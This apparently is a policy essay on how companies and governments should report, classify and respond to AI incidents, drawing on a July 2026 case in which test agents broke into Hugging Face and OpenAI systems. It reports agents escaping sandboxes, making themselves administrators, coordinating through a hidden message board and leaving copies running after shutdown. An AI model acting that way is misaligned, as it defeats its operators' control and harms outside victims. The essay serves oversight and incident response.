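*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Others would require independent investigations of serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, the preservation of data, and plans to fix failures and share the lessons. The brief also recommends that governments test safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports.

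The proposal on internal use would matter more in Europe than in California. SB 53 already applies to models that a developer has never released, and its report form includes a question about internal use. The gap in California's law is the amount of harm required before a developer must report. In the EU, a developer can argue that an attack during a test is exempt however much harm it does. Closing the EU gap should impose a fairly small burden, because few companies train such models. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

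Near misses are harder to handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events that could have resulted in harm but did not. That describes almost any agent's attempt to get past the limits of its sandbox, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made such attempts in 59% of runs in one set of coding tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, officials might receive thousands of reports of blocked actions and miss the few that mattered. The AI Office would struggle with that volume. When the drafters finished the code in 2025, they were already urging the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people.

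Having to report too much could also make companies less careful, because a developer that must report every escape attempt it finds has a reason to run fewer tests or read fewer transcripts. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about risk assessments and suggest minimum requirements so that companies cannot avoid reports by looking less hard. They would also let companies combine and anonymize reports and, in an emergency, send a brief notice first and the details later.

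The industry's alternative is to keep much of this reporting voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents large AI developers, distinguishes formal incident reporting from informal information sharing, in which a developer might brief an agency on an emerging threat. Informal sharing is useful for findings that nobody yet knows how to classify. But the recent record of voluntary disclosure is poor. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized. Google did not tell the public about Gemini's three break-ins until The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

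A workable rule would probably define near misses by what an agent did rather than by what could have followed. For example, a developer might have to report promptly whenever an agent gains administrator rights it should not have or enters an outsider's system without permission. Blocked attempts could be listed in a periodic summary. California already has a channel for this, since it requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

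The July incident at OpenAI shows what such a rule might achieve. Responders discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over Artifactory, the package store. A report would have been due on July 20 under a 15-day deadline, a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, or on July 8 under a 72-hour deadline, three days before the attack. A state official who received a short form on July 8 would probably not have stopped anything. But just as OpenAI was resuming its hacking tests, someone there would have had to write down that its agents had made themselves administrators. The leaders who approved the restart did not know about the message board, and preparing the report might have led someone to ask how the agents had coordinated.

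Better reports also create more legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on what the company told the attorney general's office about losing control of its agents. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but others can still use the facts in it.

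A safe harbor could reduce this risk, but a broad one would let a careless company protect itself by reporting quickly. A narrower one would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying evidence available. Prosecutors could still demand the June 27 alert from OpenAI's records, but they could not use the company's prompt report of it as proof of fault.

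## What the classification changes in the response

A company can report an incident within days and explain it later, but its engineers have to start work at once. If they treat it as a security breach, they look for the vulnerability the agent used to get in. If they treat it as a loss of control, they also have to deal with the agent, which may be working for thousands of other customers at the time.

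### The ordinary security response

Security teams have a well-rehearsed routine for intrusions. They find the entry point, remove the intruder, replace stolen credentials, repair the flaw and tell the people affected. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets out a standard version for US federal agencies, which must also coordinate with one another and track whether their repairs worked.

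Hugging Face followed this routine in July 2026. It fixed the two dataset-processing flaws that had let the intruder run code, removed the intruder from its clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace theirs. It also checked that the software it publishes was clean, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The intruder had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

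Hugging Face could do all this without knowing whose agent it faced, because a company has to replace a stolen password whether a person or a language model stole it.

Hugging Face did need to know what the agent had done, and finding out was harder than it expected. The attack log was long and included decoy activity. Hugging Face first gave it to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

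The agents in the log had faced no such obstacle, because OpenAI had switched off their classifiers for the test. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one. AI companies could also relax some safeguards for professional responders, but they would have to check carefully who was asking, because the spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 also said they were doing defensive security work.

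### What a loss-of-control response adds

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but could not shut them down. The table compares a security team's work with the additional work that a loss of control requires.

| Task | Security response | What a loss-of-control response adds | Who can do the added work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity | Cut off the intruder's access | Stop the model wherever it runs | Whoever hosts the model |
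| Find the extent | Trace which machines and data the intruder reached | Look for the same behavior in other copies and related models | Developer and operators |
| Keep evidence | Save server logs | Save transcripts, instructions and the exact model version | Developer and operators |
| Repair the cause | Close the flaw and replace credentials | Examine the model's training and instructions | Developer |
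| Resume work | Restart once the systems are clean | Decide whether anyone may use the model again | Developer's executives, ideally with outside advice |

Stopping a model everywhere can be expensive. Suppose Northgate's model breaks into a stranger's server during a test, while other copies write code for Northgate's staff and book trucks for Pell Freight. Northgate can end the test in minutes, but if it stops every copy, Pell's trucks stand idle. Northgate could reasonably stop the copies with similar tools and instructions first, search the records of the rest, and widen the shutdown if it finds the same behavior. Companies can easily overlook a copy. OpenAI found one more version of its research model after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

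The two responses can also conflict. A security team wants to wipe and rebuild a compromised machine quickly, but this may destroy evidence about the agent. When OpenAI rebuilt its package store, Artifactory, in early July, it wiped the message board through which its agents had been cooperating. Responders should copy a machine before rebuilding it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System-related causes include a model's training data, contextual causes include hidden instructions from an attacker, and cognitive causes include the agent misunderstanding a request. The paper recommends that developers and operators keep information that helps investigators tell these apart, such as activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools.

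If Pell's agent emails out the customer list, a log of its actions might look the same in all three cases. To check for a hidden instruction, Pell would need the delivery notice the agent had just read. Northgate would need the same version of the model to test whether it sends the list again without such an instruction. If Northgate has since replaced that version with an update, it may learn very little from the test.

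### Doing too little and doing too much

Fixing only a company's systems can leave the problem unsolved. After OpenAI's repairs in early July, agents were back on the internet about a day after testing resumed. Such repairs are a good defense against a particular intruder, but OpenAI was about to launch thousands more agents with the same training and many of the same impossible tasks.

Hugging Face's repairs could not protect anyone else either. Six days after it shut the agents out, agents took over OpenAI's research cluster.

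Running the longer response for every fault would waste time. When the clerk at Pell enters the wrong fuel surcharge and the billing agent overcharges 400 customers, Pell needs to correct the number and send refunds. Northgate could spend weeks studying the model's training and learn nothing, because the model did the arithmetic correctly. After enough false alarms, staff would probably stop taking the procedure seriously.

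A simple comparison helps with the decision to pause an agent. Let C be the cost of the pause, L the loss if the agent repeats the behavior in the meantime, and p the probability that it will. Pausing is worthwhile if

p × L > C.

If pausing Pell's agent for two days costs $20,000 and a repeat would cost $1 million, Pell should pause it whenever the chance of a repeat is above 2%. If a repeat would cost only $5,000 in refunds, the pause would cost more than it saves even if a repeat were certain. The cost of a repeat should include losses to outsiders, which a company may be tempted to leave out.

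Nobody knows these numbers in the first hour, but rough guesses are often enough. An agent that has made itself an administrator can do so much damage that even a small chance of a repeat justifies stopping it. Saving transcripts takes little effort and the chance to do it soon passes, so a company should do it for almost any unexplained action. Examining the training takes a lot of work and can usually wait until someone has ruled out simpler causes.

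### Acting before the motive is known

On July 13, Hugging Face could not tell whether a person had sent the agents, and leaving them on its servers while it found out would have been foolish. Even with the transcripts, Anthropic took six weeks to revise its view of why its own models had attacked outside parties.

Early labels should therefore be provisional, and urgent measures should not depend on them. A responder who settles on a label too soon may stop looking for the other cause. Suppose Pell decides that its agent leaked the customer list on its own and replaces it with another company's agent. If the real cause was an instruction hidden in a delivery notice, the attacker can send another notice to the new agent. Pell could also make the opposite mistake, blaming an attacker when the agent acted on its own, and search for a culprit who does not exist while the agent's other copies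 keep working.

Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model it had faced, but both possibilities it mentioned assumed that an attacker had chosen the model. It did not mention that an AI company might have lost track of its own test, which would have seemed far-fetched to most people at the time.

### The federal practices of October 2026

In May, NIST proposed writing separate guidance for attacks on AI systems and for the misuse and malfunction of AI. In an abstract for NIST's workshop that month (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote that every phase of the existing response process "requires rethinking" when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. Saul was describing attacks on AI, but by the end of July intrusions by AI had become the more pressing problem.

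The guidance that appeared on October 16 deals with that problem. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. (The NSA is the National Security Agency. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI.)

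The agencies use "control incident" to mean that an agent took a significant action that nobody instructed it to take and that broke its operator's stated or implied limits. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, because the first term describes what an AI system does and the second describes what happens to a computer system or its data. The attack on Hugging Face fits both definitions, while an agent that makes an unauthorized payment from its operator's own account may have caused only a control incident.

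This definition combines the direction test with the authorization test. If an attacker hijacks an agent through a hidden instruction, the agencies consider its actions instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition would therefore exclude the AI tool hijacked in the Binance theft. Because it includes implied limits, it covers the hacking tests whose prompts never specified which systems were in scope. It does not require harm to outsiders or difficulty in regaining control. A blocked escape attempt can count as a near miss if it created a foreseeable risk of a control incident, so companies would have reason to record attempts that the Tencent formula leaves out.

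The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Many of the preparation steps seem to address what went wrong at OpenAI. Companies should use infrastructure once and then discard it, restrict how agents communicate with each other, state the scope of each task, and limit network access to an approved list where they can. They should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws. The agencies also want companies to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored.

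Hoefer notes that after an incident, companies should reconstruct what the agents did from tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before agents resume work. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance also calls for policies on when to shut down a model or test. Executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after staff have told them the risks. Executive involvement would have helped in July only if someone had also told OpenAI's leaders about the message board.

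Some practices apply only to incidents above a certain severity, but the agencies leave severity scores for future work and tell companies to establish their own in the meantime. One company could therefore fully investigate an event that another quickly closes.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The objection is partly fair, because the guidance is mainly for the organizations that run the agents, though it tells them to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident. Such a channel is useful only if the victim knows whom to contact, and Hugging Face did not. CISA has since issued defensive guidance for potential victims, as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more attacks that use AI (Eddy, 2026, *CISA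 calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

### When switching it off is not enough

Most of these practices assume that somebody can still shut the agent down. Gruetzemacher plans for cases in which that would be extremely costly, and he divides the response into containment and threat neutralization. Containment cuts an AI system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centers, networks and electricity. Neutralization then removes the threat before anyone restores those services. If people restore them too early, an AI system that has hidden copies of itself may start up again.

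OpenAI's restart in July was a small example of this mistake, because the company had not changed what made its agents look for a way out.

For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails, and systems should restart in a diagnostic "safe mode". If an AI system is working against people, he instead recommends escalation, in which people take each step deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

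More drastic steps require higher authority. A developer can isolate a single data center. Disrupting national networks requires government action, and shutting down power grids requires the highest political authorization and very high confidence that the emergency is real. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for power grids because a false alarm could do so much harm.

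His choice between the two methods depends on whether the AI is an adversary, which responders often cannot tell at first. They could trip the circuit breaker immediately and refuse to reset it until they have ruled out an adversary. This sacrifices some of the breaker's main advantage, a quick reset, and makes every real accident last longer. The delay is usually acceptable inside a single company, but it might not be for a country's payment system.

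People can also practice these decisions in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an invented emergency. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises about a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI lab, and concluded that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do. An exercise's results depend heavily on the scenario its designers choose, so this was fairly weak evidence at the time. But the following summer, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at a real alert and advised that the run could continue.

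The federal practices also call for drills, which the companies would run themselves. A good drill would begin with an ambiguous alert like that one. If the organizers announce an emergency at the start, participants don't practice recognizing one, which is the step OpenAI's staff got wrong.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. A test METR described in October offers some support for this. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misalignment and found several new vulnerabilities. Johnson also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models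 during tests, because people cannot read that much data. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

### Who investigates the cause

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's first announcement, METR proposed a system of independent investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

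The investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether their training caused their behavior.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. Because this work is slow, METR suggests publishing the results of narrower inquiries first.

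METR's August investigation of OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's planned fixes. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings when writing its report, so agreement between the two accounts is not always independent confirmation.

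A company that invites investigators can also set the terms of the investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that the review existed. The reviewers expect different terms in future.

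Johnson reports that critics ask why AI companies rely on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research when established incident response firms exist. Those firms are good at tracing an intruder through a network, but they may have little experience determining whether a model learned to break rules in training. A joint team would cover both kinds of work. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Congress could demand records that a company would not volunteer, but it would need technical experts to interpret them.

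Companies have a legitimate reason to limit investigators' access, because investigators can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can work on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, which reduces this risk while still letting them see the evidence.

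### Recording both labels

A company could record separately whether there was a security breach and whether there was a control incident, since it does not have to choose between the two labels on the first day. It could mark each as unknown, suspected, confirmed or ruled out. It would review both labels after 72 hours, after 30 days, before anyone used the model again, and whenever important evidence appeared.

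The table shows how this could have worked for the attack on Hugging Face, using the federal definition of a control incident. Hugging Face keeps the only record until July 20, when OpenAI discovers its own involvement and starts a second one.

| Date in 2026 | What the company knew | Breach | Control incident | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 13, Hugging Face | An intruder had stolen credentials | Confirmed | Unknown | Remove the intruder and save the logs |
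| July 16, 72 hours later | An autonomous agent system had carried out the attack | Confirmed | Unknown | Ask AI developers to check their own agents |
| July 20, OpenAI | Its agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | Confirmed | Suspected | Stop the tests; save transcripts and model versions |
| July 23, 72 hours later | Staff reported the research model shut down | Confirmed | Suspected | Check for other copies and for outside instructions |
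| July 29, new evidence | Another version had still been in use | Confirmed | Suspected | Shut it down and search its records |
| August 19, 30 days after discovery | Transcripts showed agents knowingly exceeding their task | Confirmed | Confirmed | Examine training |
| Before any reuse | Results of the training review and new tests | Confirmed | Confirmed | Retrain, restrict or retire the model |

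The "unknown" entry on July 16 might have made the most difference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. If someone at Hugging Face had been trying to fill in that entry, they might have asked OpenAI to check its own agents. An answer that day would have come three days before OpenAI made the connection and two days before agents took over its research cluster. This is easier to see in hindsight, since Hugging Face had no special reason to suspect OpenAI, which was a customer.

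If four people spend an hour at each of five reviews, one incident takes 20 hours of work. That is negligible after an attack like this one, but 300 minor faults would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A company could reserve the double record for cases in which an agent enters a system, gains rights it should not have, or does something serious that nobody can explain. For a minor fault such as overcharging a customer, the company would issue a refund and record the error in an ordinary log.

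Two labels could also leave two teams waiting for each other to act. One person should therefore have the authority to lead both teams, and to stop the model before anyone has confirmed either label.

The legal risk is harder to remove. A plaintiff can use a dated entry of "suspected" to show when the company began to worry, so its lawyers may prefer "unknown" for as long as possible. Fixed review dates help a little, because a company that still writes "unknown" after 30 days has to explain what it has done in that time. The company should also keep the earlier entries, so that it can't quietly replace an embarrassing label with a milder one. Anthropic published both of its diagnoses, which lets outsiders see what changed and judge whether the evidence justified the change.

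Provisional labels can cause needless alarm if companies announce them as findings. A victim mostly needs to know what the agent took, which credentials to replace, and whether more agents may be coming. OpenAI could give Hugging Face some of that information on July 20, long before anyone had worked out the agents' goals.
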